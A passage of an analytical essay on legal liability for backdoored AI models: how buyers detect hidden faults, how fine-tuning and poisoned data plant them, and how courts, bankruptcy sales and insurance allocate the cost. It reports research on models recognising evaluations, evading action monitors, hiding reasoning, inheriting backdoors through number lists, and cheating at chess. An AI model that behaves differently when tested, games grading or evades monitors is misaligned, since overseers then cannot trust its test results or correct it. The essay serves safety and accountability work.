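Now suppose that the backdoors are of a new kind that the scan catches only 10% of the time. It misses 45 of the 50 faulty models and passes the same 855 sound ones, so 45 of the 900 models with a clean report have a backdoor. That is 5%, the same risk B faced before the scan, because the scan flags faulty models no more often than sound ones.

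B can't easily tell which of these cases it is in, because researchers measure detection rates on backdoors they already know about. A second scan would help only if it caught faults that the first one missed.

### Models that recognise a test

A model's behaviour can change when its input looks like a test, whereas sampling soil does not change how much arsenic it contains. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour at a clinic, though it does not prove that the model behaves worse outside tests.

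Experts with far better access than a typical buyer disagree about how to interpret a model's good behaviour in tests. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. A buyer with the weights can at least look for signs that a model recognises an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was under evaluation but didn't mention this in its answer.

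Testers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this evidence is shrinking. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Newer models were also more likely than older ones to get past a monitor that checked only their actions. AISI's technical report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects models' thinking to become harder to monitor, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026).

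Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, could make up for some of this loss. Anthropic's team long aimed at a complete account of how models work, but this has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going well, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a year earlier. So no inspection of the weights can yet certify for B that a large model is free of hidden faults.

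### What the seller can tell the buyer

B may hope that A's test results will reveal a fault that B can't find itself. Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed test results of any developer. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to exist undetected. For severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, which describes many backdoors, it claims only that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges that such faults may be harder to find than expected and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

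In October, the evaluation group METR reviewed that report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

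Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review, though it made no redactions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A buyer who relied on the published report would probably have formed too favourable a view, so a buyer should ask for the unedited report and the examples behind it.

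A seller can also overlook its own incidents. By July 2026 Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth case, from January. Staff found it in August while collecting material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Many start-ups for sale could not afford a search on that scale, so an honest list of known incidents may still be incomplete.

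### What company B could have found

With a few weeks of competent testing, B would probably have found frequent faults, such as invented answers or a habit of agreeing with whatever the user proposes. Testers can find weak safeguards too, but only where they think to look. To learn whether the training data included pirated books, B would rely on A's training log.

The backdoor in A's model is a harder case. B could have scanned the weights before the deal closed, and the trigger is a fixed product code, which suits the scanners. But Microsoft's scanner did best on backdoors with a single fixed output, and this backdoor's wrong dose varies by drug. A's model is also about 36 times as large as the largest model tested. A scan might have found the backdoor, but a court could not fairly assume that it would have.

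B would have had little chance of finding a backdoor that a dishonest seller had designed to escape detection, or behaviour that appears only when the input shows no sign of being a test. No report on A's weights could cover a fault that emerges only after later fine-tuning.

A buyer that accepted a few weeks of online testing should not qualify for a defence modelled on "all appropriate inquiries", because it has learned little about rare faults. A buyer that obtained the weights and training data, ran the available scans and recorded what they could not cover has a much better case. Even then, a clean result is good evidence only about the kinds of fault those scans can detect.

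Better scanners would also weaken the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, which the EU's Product Liability Directive allows. A could lose that defence once a scanner existed that could find its backdoor, even if A had never run the scanner.

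## Whether harm can be traced to the original training or to a later change

If a scan found a backdoor in company C's version of the model, it would not show whether company A's training or C's fine-tuning had put it there. Most rules that divide responsibility between a developer and a modifier depend on which of them introduced the flaw. Experiments since 2023 suggest that this is often hard to determine, partly because the same fine-tuning can badly damage one model and leave another unharmed.

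### Small changes, large damage

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chatbots on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after the fine-tuning. The share that drew a fully harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama 2. In a separate test, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised its share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

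*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) later confirmed the effect with even less data. Training on 100 harmless examples was enough to take models from answering none of the harmful requests to answering more than half. To find the reason, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a model on its own answers to ordinary questions. This did far less damage than training on human-written answers to the same questions, so the new content seems to matter more than the act of fine-tuning.

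Medical fine-tuning, which is what C did, can make a model more or less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compares two medical models with the general models they came from, using conversations in Japanese. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that one medical model, UltraMedical, was safer than its original, while three others were less safe. A court therefore could not assume that C's training on hospital records had made the model less safe, and would need evidence about C's own version.

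Narrow training can also produce bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and some of its answers to unrelated questions then expressed a wish to harm people, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Their best-known figure, 20% of answers, comes from eight questions that they picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Other data can have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% after narrow fine-tuning on medicine, finance or sport, and *Position* (2026) reports about 5% after training on data with no malicious content.

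Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models. GPT-4o was affected again, but only two of the open models were affected in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Models that behaved better at the start tended to deteriorate more. So if a modifier trains a model on insecure code and the result is dangerous, the choice of original model partly explains why.

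Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found more direct evidence of this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They recorded a model's internal activity on a set of questions before fine-tuning, and used it to predict how harmful the model's answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained between a fifth and a half of the variation from question to question. The fine-tuning data mattered too, since different data sets gave the same model different faults. Neither the original developer nor the modifier could plausibly claim that the other had caused all the harm.

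### Faults that pass from one model to another

A model can also pick up a fault from text that another model wrote, even if the text is unrelated to the fault. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the numbers alone, and it came to prefer the same animal.

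Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) extended the result to backdoors in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. The training text for the student contained only number lists, yet the student answered 23.5% of questions with a woman's name in French and none of those with a man's. In another test, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess cheated in 58.3% of its games, against 10.9% for the unmodified model. In both tests, the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number, which a company with only the text would not have.

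Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on the settings of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also faded if the model's standing instructions differed between training and use. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two model families, OLMo and Qwen. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes traits that faded only slowly as they passed down a chain of models, and cites a study in which ordinary prose carried a trait between models of different designs. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass, though not reliably, through the scores that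 one model gives another in training.

Text that contains no trace of a fault can usually pass it from one model to another only if both were built from the same original, which can help a court work out where a fault came from. Suppose a company trains its model on text from A's faulty model and the same fault appears. If the two models share an original, the text could have carried the fault even if nothing in it shows the fault. If they don't, the claimant would need to find the fault in the text itself or explain how else it was passed on.

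### Two data sets that do harm only together

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then mixed the same lists with 100,000 clean ones that the original model had written for other users. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the Michael lists alone had no effect, and training on twenty times as many of them produced German at most 4% of the time.

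Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training can attribute the German to either, and it favours the task. An ordinary conversation contains no number task, so nothing happens. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Let *n*ₚ be the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, and *q* the similarity between the two kinds of task, from 0 to 1. The student should then show this fraction of the teacher's behaviour:

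L = 1 / [1 + c/*n*ₚ + c/(a + *q* × *n*꜀)]

Here *a* and *c* are constants for how strongly training resists attributing what is in the poisoned lists to the task or the name. With the paper's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean lists are added. Adding unrelated clean data (*q* = 0) instead leaves the result at 3%.

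The same thing happened with a more worrying behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model following an instruction to game the way its work was graded. A student trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%.

These experiments used small models, and the poisoned and clean data went into the same round of fine-tuning. They don't show that clean hospital records added months or years later could activate false pages from A's original training. The result applies more directly to a company that buys training data from several suppliers, because a supplier could test its own data, find it harmless and still contribute to a backdoor.

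### How a court decides what caused an injury

Courts usually begin by asking whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's wrong, which is called the but-for test. The claimant normally has to show that it probably would not have. After a car crash, the court can only imagine what would have happened otherwise, but in a case about an AI model, engineers can often test it. If A's original weights still exist, the engineers can enter the nurse's note into both A's model and C's and compare the doses. Most models' output is partly random, so they would repeat the comparison many times.

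The comparison works only if someone kept the exact note, because it contained the product code. *Acting with AI* proposes using a stored log of the interaction as the main evidence in such cases.

The but-for test is easy to apply to the German experiment. The backdoor required both the poisoned lists and the clean lists, so both are causes. Negligence is harder to establish because the victim must show that someone was careless. The party that added the clean data did nothing that looks wrong, and the supplier of the poisoned data would cite its own tests. Under strict product liability, the victim can avoid this problem by suing the company that sold the finished model.

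The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose C's hospital records contained the same false pages as A's web data. Each company could say that the other's data would have created the backdoor anyway, and D would lose against both. US courts avoid this result by asking whether each cause was a substantial factor in the harm. A Minnesota court did so in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), where a fire from a railway engine had merged with another fire before reaching the claimant's property.

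In other cases, only one of two careless parties caused the harm, and the victim cannot tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit his eye. California's Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that he had not caused the injury. D could use this rule against A and C, but only after showing that both had been careless.

### The presumptions in Article 10

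EU law would help D more. Besides presumptions of a defect, Article 10 of the European Parliament and Council's Product Liability Directive contains two presumptions about causation. Under one, if D has established the defect and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury. Kidney damage after a tenfold dose of a drug that harms the kidneys would fit this well.

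The other presumption is for technically difficult cases. If D still has excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link after the companies have disclosed their evidence, but can show that it is likely, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both. The defendant can rebut either presumption. To obtain disclosure, D must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must also protect trade secrets, which may limit who can examine A's weights.

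These presumptions connect the defect with the injury. They do not establish whether A or C introduced the defect, but the Directive's other rules leave that for the companies to resolve. A has the burden of proving that the defect probably arose later, and it cannot reduce what it owes D by blaming C.

Once C has paid D, C may want to recover some of the money from A. National law governs that dispute. If it lets C take over D's claim, C could benefit from the presumptions. Otherwise, C might have to prove A's contribution without them. The Directive's rules on disclosing evidence apply between the claimant and a defendant, not between two defendants.

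### Evidence of where a fault began

Comparing behaviour before and after the change gives the most direct evidence, and it measures common faults well. If A's model gives a wrong dose for 100 of 10,000 questions and C's for 500 of the same 10,000, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. But *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning could change with the set of test questions and with the automated judge that scored the answers.

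Comparing a modified model with the original is a much weaker test when the change may have added a backdoor. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave fully harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests, not far above the original's 1.8%. When they added three trigger words to the requests, its rate rose to 63.3%.

Both companies also need to have kept the right files. Fraser and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning five times, changing only the random numbers the training program used. In the most extreme case, one of the resulting models complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. So if C had deleted the version the clinic used, repeating the training would give only an approximate copy.

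A hash, the digital fingerprint of a file, would show whether a model file is the one that was transferred, because changing a single weight produces a different hash. A digital signature also ties the file to its signer. Together they identify the file with practical certainty, provided that the companies recorded the hash at the time of the transfer and kept the signing key safe. They do not show whether the weights were already faulty. A mismatch does not prove that anyone altered the model's behaviour, because harmlessly converting the file to another format also changes the hash.

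If C denied that it had started from A's model, D could check using the method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025). The tester gives both models random fragments of text, counts how often they continue with the same word, and checks whether C's model agrees with A's more often than with unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a relationship, and two unrelated models trained on similar data can look related.

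*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reports better results from multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely give. In one demonstration with 40 such questions, a related model gave the same answer as the original to 39 and an unrelated model to 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. A match is strong evidence when D already suspects a particular model, but a search through 5,000 unrelated models would produce about 50 false matches. Both methods assume that nobody has tried to disguise the model, and C would have a motive to disguise it once a lawsuit was likely. Neither method can show that a fault came from the shared original.

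Training records can help show whether harm came from the original training or a later change. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every five steps and could see when the misbehaviour began, which was usually after the model had learned most of its task. Similar copies from C would show whether the wrong doses were there from the start or appeared during fine-tuning. Records of the data can prove that A trained on the false pages, but they are easier to misread. An expert who examines one data set by itself could miss the kind of combination that Clarke and colleagues found.

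### Dividing the cost between A and C

Suppose A's model gives a wrong dose for 1% of questions and C's fine-tuned version does so for 5%. Hospitals ask C's version 10,000 questions, and it gives 500 wrong doses, each causing $10,000 of harm, for a total of $5 million. Suppose also that both companies were careless and that C's version repeats all 100 errors A's model would have made. This last assumption needs checking question by question, because fine-tuning could instead have removed those 100 errors and added 500 new ones.

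The obvious division, one fifth to A and four fifths to C, is right only if the two causes act separately. Engineers cannot tell from the two error rates whether they do. To find out, they would have to apply C's fine-tuning to a version of A's model without the original fault.

| Version tested | Error rate if the causes are separate | Error rate if they interact |
|---|---|---|
| Sound original | 0% | 0% |
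| A's faulty original | 1% | 1% |
| Sound original with C's fine-tuning | 4% | 0% |
| A's faulty original with C's fine-tuning | 5% | 5% |

In the right-hand column, C's fine-tuning is harmless on a sound model but makes A's fault five times as frequent. None of the 500 errors would have happened if A's model had been sound, and 400 of them would not have happened without C's fine-tuning. A is therefore a cause of $5 million of harm and C of $4 million, which adds up to $9 million when the total harm is $5 million.

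The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide the cost. It averages what each cause adds over both possible orders. If A's fault comes first, it adds 1 percentage point and C's fine-tuning adds 4. If C's fine-tuning comes first, it adds nothing and A's fault adds 5. The averages are 3 points for A and 2 for C, so A's share rises from 20% to 60% although the two original error rates are the same.

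| Rule | Separate causes | Interacting causes |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, when nobody can tell which errors are which | C owes $5 million, A nothing | Each is liable for the full $5 million |
| But-for test, when engineers can trace each error | A owes $1 million, C $4 million | A is liable for $5 million, C for $4 million |
| Shares in proportion to contribution | A owes $1 million, C $4 million | A owes $3 million, C $2 million |

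A pays nothing in the first case because each error has only a 20% chance of coming from A's fault, which is less than the claimant has to prove. If both companies are liable for the same injury, the victim still collects only once, and in many US states a jury would divide the cost according to how careless each company was. Under the EU Directive, C would probably owe the victims the whole $5 million in either column, because it sold the finished product. With separate causes, A could owe $1 million, or the full sum if its licence put C's changes within A's control.

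The most convenient test, putting the same questions to the original model, is also unreliable when the original training and the later change interact. A's original model would answer 400 of the 500 questions correctly, so A would seem to have had no part in the errors on those 400. Hacker and Holweg's proposal to compare the model before and after modification could lead to the same mistake.

The missing measurement would take a lot of computation. In the earlier example, A's training took about 50,000 times as much computation as C's fine-tuning, so engineers could easily repeat C's work but could hardly retrain A's model without the planted pages. They could apply C's fine-tuning to another company's model, but Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that it may affect that model quite differently.

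Without that measurement, the outcome depends largely on who has to prove what. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes a rule based on Superfund, under which each company is liable for its share and has to supply the proof if it disputes that share. The shares would reflect how far each company's intentions shaped the harmful output. This works when a modifier deliberately strips out safeguards, but it gives little guidance on a backdoor that neither company intended. For latent hazards, the burden of proof is the more useful part of the proposal, because it gives A and C a reason to keep their weights, logs and training records, which D cannot recreate.

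## Whether anyone remains who can pay or repair

The patient, D, may prove that company A's training caused the wrong dose, but a court judgment is worth little if A has no money. The clinic's other patients also need someone who can fix the model. After a business is sold, the company that owes D money may be unable to make that fix, because the seller may keep the debts while the buyer gets the weights and the engineers.

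### Firms that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay everything a court orders it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a defendant also has too little reason to prevent accidents. A firm with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because it can't lose more than it has.

Let *x* be the cost of a firm's precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *L* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. Under strict liability, a firm that cares only about its expected costs and has assets smaller than the harm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead.

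Suppose A has $10 million and a backdoor could cause $100 million of harm. Better data filtering costs $150,000 and cuts the chance of that harm from 2% to 1%, which prevents $1 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, A does not buy the filtering, because A can pay at most $10 million and so saves only $100,000 in expected payments. This problem is worst with thinly funded start-ups, which have the least to lose. Negligence gives A a stronger incentive. If a court would accept the filtering as reasonable care, A escapes liability by buying it and saves $200,000 in expected payments. With only $5 million in assets, A would save just $100,000 and would skip the filtering under either rule.

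Such firms also have little reason to insure themselves. If the firm with $30,000 bought cover for $100,000, 70% of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Compulsory insurance solves this, but Shavell found that it improves care only if insurers can see how careful each firm is and charge accordingly. Otherwise a fully insured firm loses nothing by being careless and may take less care than it did without insurance. An insurer could easily check whether A had scanned its weights for backdoors, but would find it harder to judge how well A had filtered billions of web pages.

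Lawmakers could instead require a minimum level of assets. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) warns that this may undesirably exclude some firms. A small developer might be able to pay the average cost of its accidents but not the worst case. The law can also extend liability to another party that has money. The AI LEAD Act, for example, would allow a deployer to be held liable in place of an insolvent developer. This reduces risk only if that party can influence the firm that causes the harm, and a clinic has little influence over how A trains its models.

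### What a bankruptcy sale clears

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its assets "free and clear of any interest in such property". The Code does not define "interest", and many courts read it to include successor claims that arise from the seller's use of the assets. A sale can therefore protect the buyer from much more than mortgages and similar rights. When American Airlines bought TWA's assets, for example, a federal appeals court held that it took them free of discrimination claims by TWA employees.

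*Unsuccessful Successors* (2012), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, gives two reasons for this broad reading. First, buyers pay more if they don't have to worry about old claims, which leaves more money for all the creditors. Second, an injured person who could collect in full from the buyer would do better than lenders who rank higher in the bankruptcy but can collect only from the seller's remaining assets.

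The protection is weaker against people injured after the sale. In 1994 Grumman Olson, a maker of truck bodies, made or sold a truck that FedEx later used. Grumman went bankrupt, and in 2003 Morgan Olson bought part of its business under an order that excluded successor liability. In 2008 a FedEx employee, Denise Frederico, was seriously injured in an accident involving the truck. She and her husband sued Morgan Olson in New Jersey, arguing that it had continued Grumman's product line.

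The bankruptcy court let the suit go ahead. Frederico had no contact with Grumman before the sale, so she had no claim that the sale could extinguish, and nobody could have notified her of the sale. A federal district court upheld the result in 2012 because enforcing the sale order against her would have denied her due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing. The district court limited its decision to the facts of the case, according to JD Supra's *Not So Fast*. Frederico still had to prove that Morgan Olson was liable under New Jersey law.

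Bankruptcy courts developed a partial solution for future victims in asbestos cases. A court appoints someone to represent people who have not yet fallen ill, and a trust set up during the bankruptcy pays them later. But those people had usually been exposed to asbestos before the bankruptcy, whereas a future patient may not have encountered the AI model by then. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the district court did not decide whether appointing a representative would have made the Grumman order binding on Frederico.

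### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors ("Old GM") went bankrupt in 2009 and sold its business to a new company ("New GM") free and clear of successor claims. New GM agreed to pay for injuries in accidents after the sale, even in cars that Old GM had made. In 2014, New GM began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Old GM had approved the switch in 2002 even though the switch had never passed testing. Car owners sued New GM for economic losses estimated at $7 billion to $10 billion, and people hurt before the sale also sued.

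In *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016), the federal appeals court in New York held that the sale order covered a claim only if it arose from Old GM's conduct before the bankruptcy and the claimant had had enough contact with Old GM to be identifiable.

| Claim against New GM | Covered by the sale order? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injury in an accident before the sale | Yes | The claim arose from Old GM's business before the bankruptcy |
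| Lost value of a car owned before the sale | Yes | The defect already existed, although the owner did not know of it |
| New GM's own misconduct after the sale | No | The claim does not depend on anything Old GM did |
| Losses of someone who bought a used car after the sale | No | The person had no contact with Old GM before the bankruptcy |

Even the covered claims over the switch could proceed, because Old GM had not given proper notice. A bankrupt company must directly notify people whose claims it knows about or could find with reasonable diligence, but a published notice is enough for unknown claims. Old GM knew or should have known about the switch, and federal law required it to keep the names and addresses of its cars' first buyers, yet it notified them only by publication. The order therefore did not stop these buyers from suing New GM, according to Heilman's summary of the ruling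 in *Elliott, et al. v. General Motors LLC*.

In its petition to the Supreme Court, General Motors objected that the ruling punished a good-faith buyer for the seller's failure to give notice. The Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The objection would be stronger from an unrelated buyer, since New GM was largely the same business under a new owner. The American Bankruptcy Institute doubts that the ruling clearly covers an outside buyer.

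The right to sue brought the owners little money. A judge later found that they could not prove their economic losses, and they settled for less than 1% of the more than $77 billion they had claimed, according to Cornerstone Research's *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation*. Cornerstone's experts worked for the defence.

The notice rule is much less helpful for latent hazards. If A goes bankrupt without knowing of the backdoor, a published notice is probably enough for patients the backdoor has already injured. If D received the wrong dose before the sale and nobody had yet connected it with the model, the sale order would probably prevent D from suing company B as A's successor, and D might also miss the deadline for claiming from A. If D received the dose a year after the sale, *Grumman* would support a good argument that the order does not apply. The cases do not settle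 this, because New GM had agreed to pay for later accidents.

### An AI company in bankruptcy

An AI company can be worth very little by the time it is sold. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and the court approved the bidding rules on 4 November, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The sale hearing is to begin eight weeks after the filing, so outsiders have little time to examine the models.

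The two winning bids include $44.7 million in cash, or about $2 for each of the 21 million user accounts that The News International reports the platform has. If one account holder in 10,000 had a valid claim for $100,000, the claims would total $210 million, nearly five times the cash. Bankruptcy costs and any secured lenders would be paid before those claims.

A bankruptcy sale order would not protect the buyer from liability for what it does with the models after the sale. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, a law firm's guide to AI bankruptcies, makes this point about models trained on unlicensed data. The same reasoning applies to a buyer that keeps supplying a model that contains a backdoor.

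The buyer may also be unable to pay a judgment. According to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026), the winning bidder for Character.AI's app and models, Smirks and Pangs, was formed in November 2026 and is wholly owned by a venture fund. Under the *Bestfoods* rule, a claimant could not normally collect from the fund. If the fund gave the new company little beyond the models and the app, a large judgment could bankrupt that company too.

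Buyers can lower their bids to allow for later claims. *Sale Free and Clear of Any Interest in Property*, by the law firm Weil Gotshal, advises them to do so after *Grumman*. But a lower bid leaves less money for people the seller has already injured.

### Indemnities, holdbacks and insurance

A buyer can also try to recover its losses from the seller or an insurer. Reed Smith recommends an indemnity for losses from "latent model triggers" that make a model behave differently in use than in evaluation. The indemnity would include customer claims, product liability and the cost of repair. It would protect B well against the backdoor in A's model, as long as A could still pay. If B bought the model "as is" in a bankruptcy sale, it would probably get no such indemnity.

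Holding back part of the price protects B even if A later runs out of money. If the price is $50 million and B holds back 10% for two years, that $5 million could pay for several serious injuries, but not for a large copyright claim. Shumaker's *AI Related M&A Risks* reports that the *Bartz* settlement paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. At that rate, $5 million would cover fewer than 1,700 books.

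Warranty insurance pays the buyer if one of the seller's factual promises proves false. A common US policy covers losses up to about 10% of the purchase price, after the buyer bears an initial loss of roughly 0.5% to 1% of the price, and lasts three years for most promises. On a $50 million purchase, B would have about $5 million of cover after bearing the first $250,000 to $500,000. B could not claim if A had promised only that it knew of no backdoor, because that promise was true. Reed Smith expects insurers to exclude known problems and some regulatory risks, so the policy probably won't cover a fault that B finds before the purchase.

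Ordinary liability insurance is becoming less dependable for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. It applies to claims over almost any use, development or deployment of AI. Some insurers sell separate cover for AI failures, but a clinic that relies on its general policy might not be covered for D's injury.

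Professional liability policies usually pay only for claims made while they are in force. So if A cancels its policy when it dissolves and does not buy tail coverage, the insurer owes nothing for an injury that comes to light later. After an open release, company C has no sale contract with A and no purchase price from which to withhold money.

### Compensation funds

A compensation fund can pay a victim when every liable company has failed. Article 8(5) of the EU's Product Liability Directive lets member states use existing compensation schemes for particular industries, or create new ones, when the liable parties are insolvent or no longer exist, or when nobody can be held liable under the Directive. The schemes should preferably not use public money, which suggests a levy on industry. But states need not set up any scheme, so D's compensation could depend on which country the clinic is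 in.

Shavell's 1986 paper describes a New Jersey fund, financed by car insurers, for people whose injurers could not pay. Most drivers had to carry insurance, so insurers were the obvious contributors. Whoever set up a similar fund for AI would first have to decide who should contribute. A levy on large developers would miss individuals and small companies that modify models, and a levy on sales would miss companies that give their weights away.

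### Who can repair the model

Engineers can repair a model without changing its weights by adding a filter, such as a check of each dose against a drug reference. They can also fine-tune the model to behave differently, or retrain it from the beginning without the bad data. If none of these works in time, they can switch the model off.

| Route | Who can filter or switch off copies in use | Who can retrain |
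|---|---|---|
| Share purchase or merger | The original company or the merged one, for copies it runs | The same company, if its data and engineers remain |
| Asset purchase | B, for copies it runs | B, if it also bought the data and tools |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Each company, for its own copies | The start-up may have the data, but the large firm has the engineers |
| Open release | Whoever runs each copy | A, but only to publish a new version |
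| Fine-tuning by C | C, for copies it runs | A for the original model, after which C must repeat its fine-tuning |
| Liquidation without a buyer | Customers with their own copies | Possibly nobody |

A filter is often the quickest repair, and it works well once engineers know the fault. After D's injury, they would have the nurse's note and could block the product code the same day. But blocking one code does not prove there are no others. Goldwasser and colleagues warned that fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor completely.

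Retraining is more thorough but can cost more than the buyer paid for the business. A's training run took 5×10²⁵ operations. If a rented chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, repeating the run would take about 35 million chip-hours and cost roughly $70 million. B paid $50 million for the whole company in the earlier pricing example, so it would almost certainly add a filter or withdraw the model instead.

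Ownership of the model may also be split. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026) observe that a bankrupt company often controls its own fine-tuning but not the pre-trained system underneath. Its buyer can change the fine-tuned version but may have to ask another company to correct a fault in the pre-trained system. If the bankrupt company is being liquidated, there may be no buyer. Builder.ai's parent filed for liquidation in 2025. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* calls this the first prominent AI insolvency of the current cycle.

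Customers can also lose their support contracts, because a bankrupt company may abandon a contract it no longer wants to perform. US law generally lets customers keep using intellectual property they have licensed, but does not make the bankrupt company continue maintenance or updates. The clinic could therefore keep a faulty model that nobody has to repair.

The EU's Product Liability Directive gives companies a reason to keep repairing their products. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by proving that a defect arose after the product was placed on the market if the cause was a missing safety update it could have supplied. After an asset purchase, the buyer can update the model, but the seller may no longer be able to. If the seller has dissolved and nobody has taken over the model, this rule cannot lead to a repair.

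### Why nobody can recall published weights

New GM could recall cars because each one was a physical object and the company had records to start from. In 2014 it announced more than 60 recalls, covering over 25 million vehicles in the United States. Published weights come with no such records, and anyone can pass on copies without telling A.

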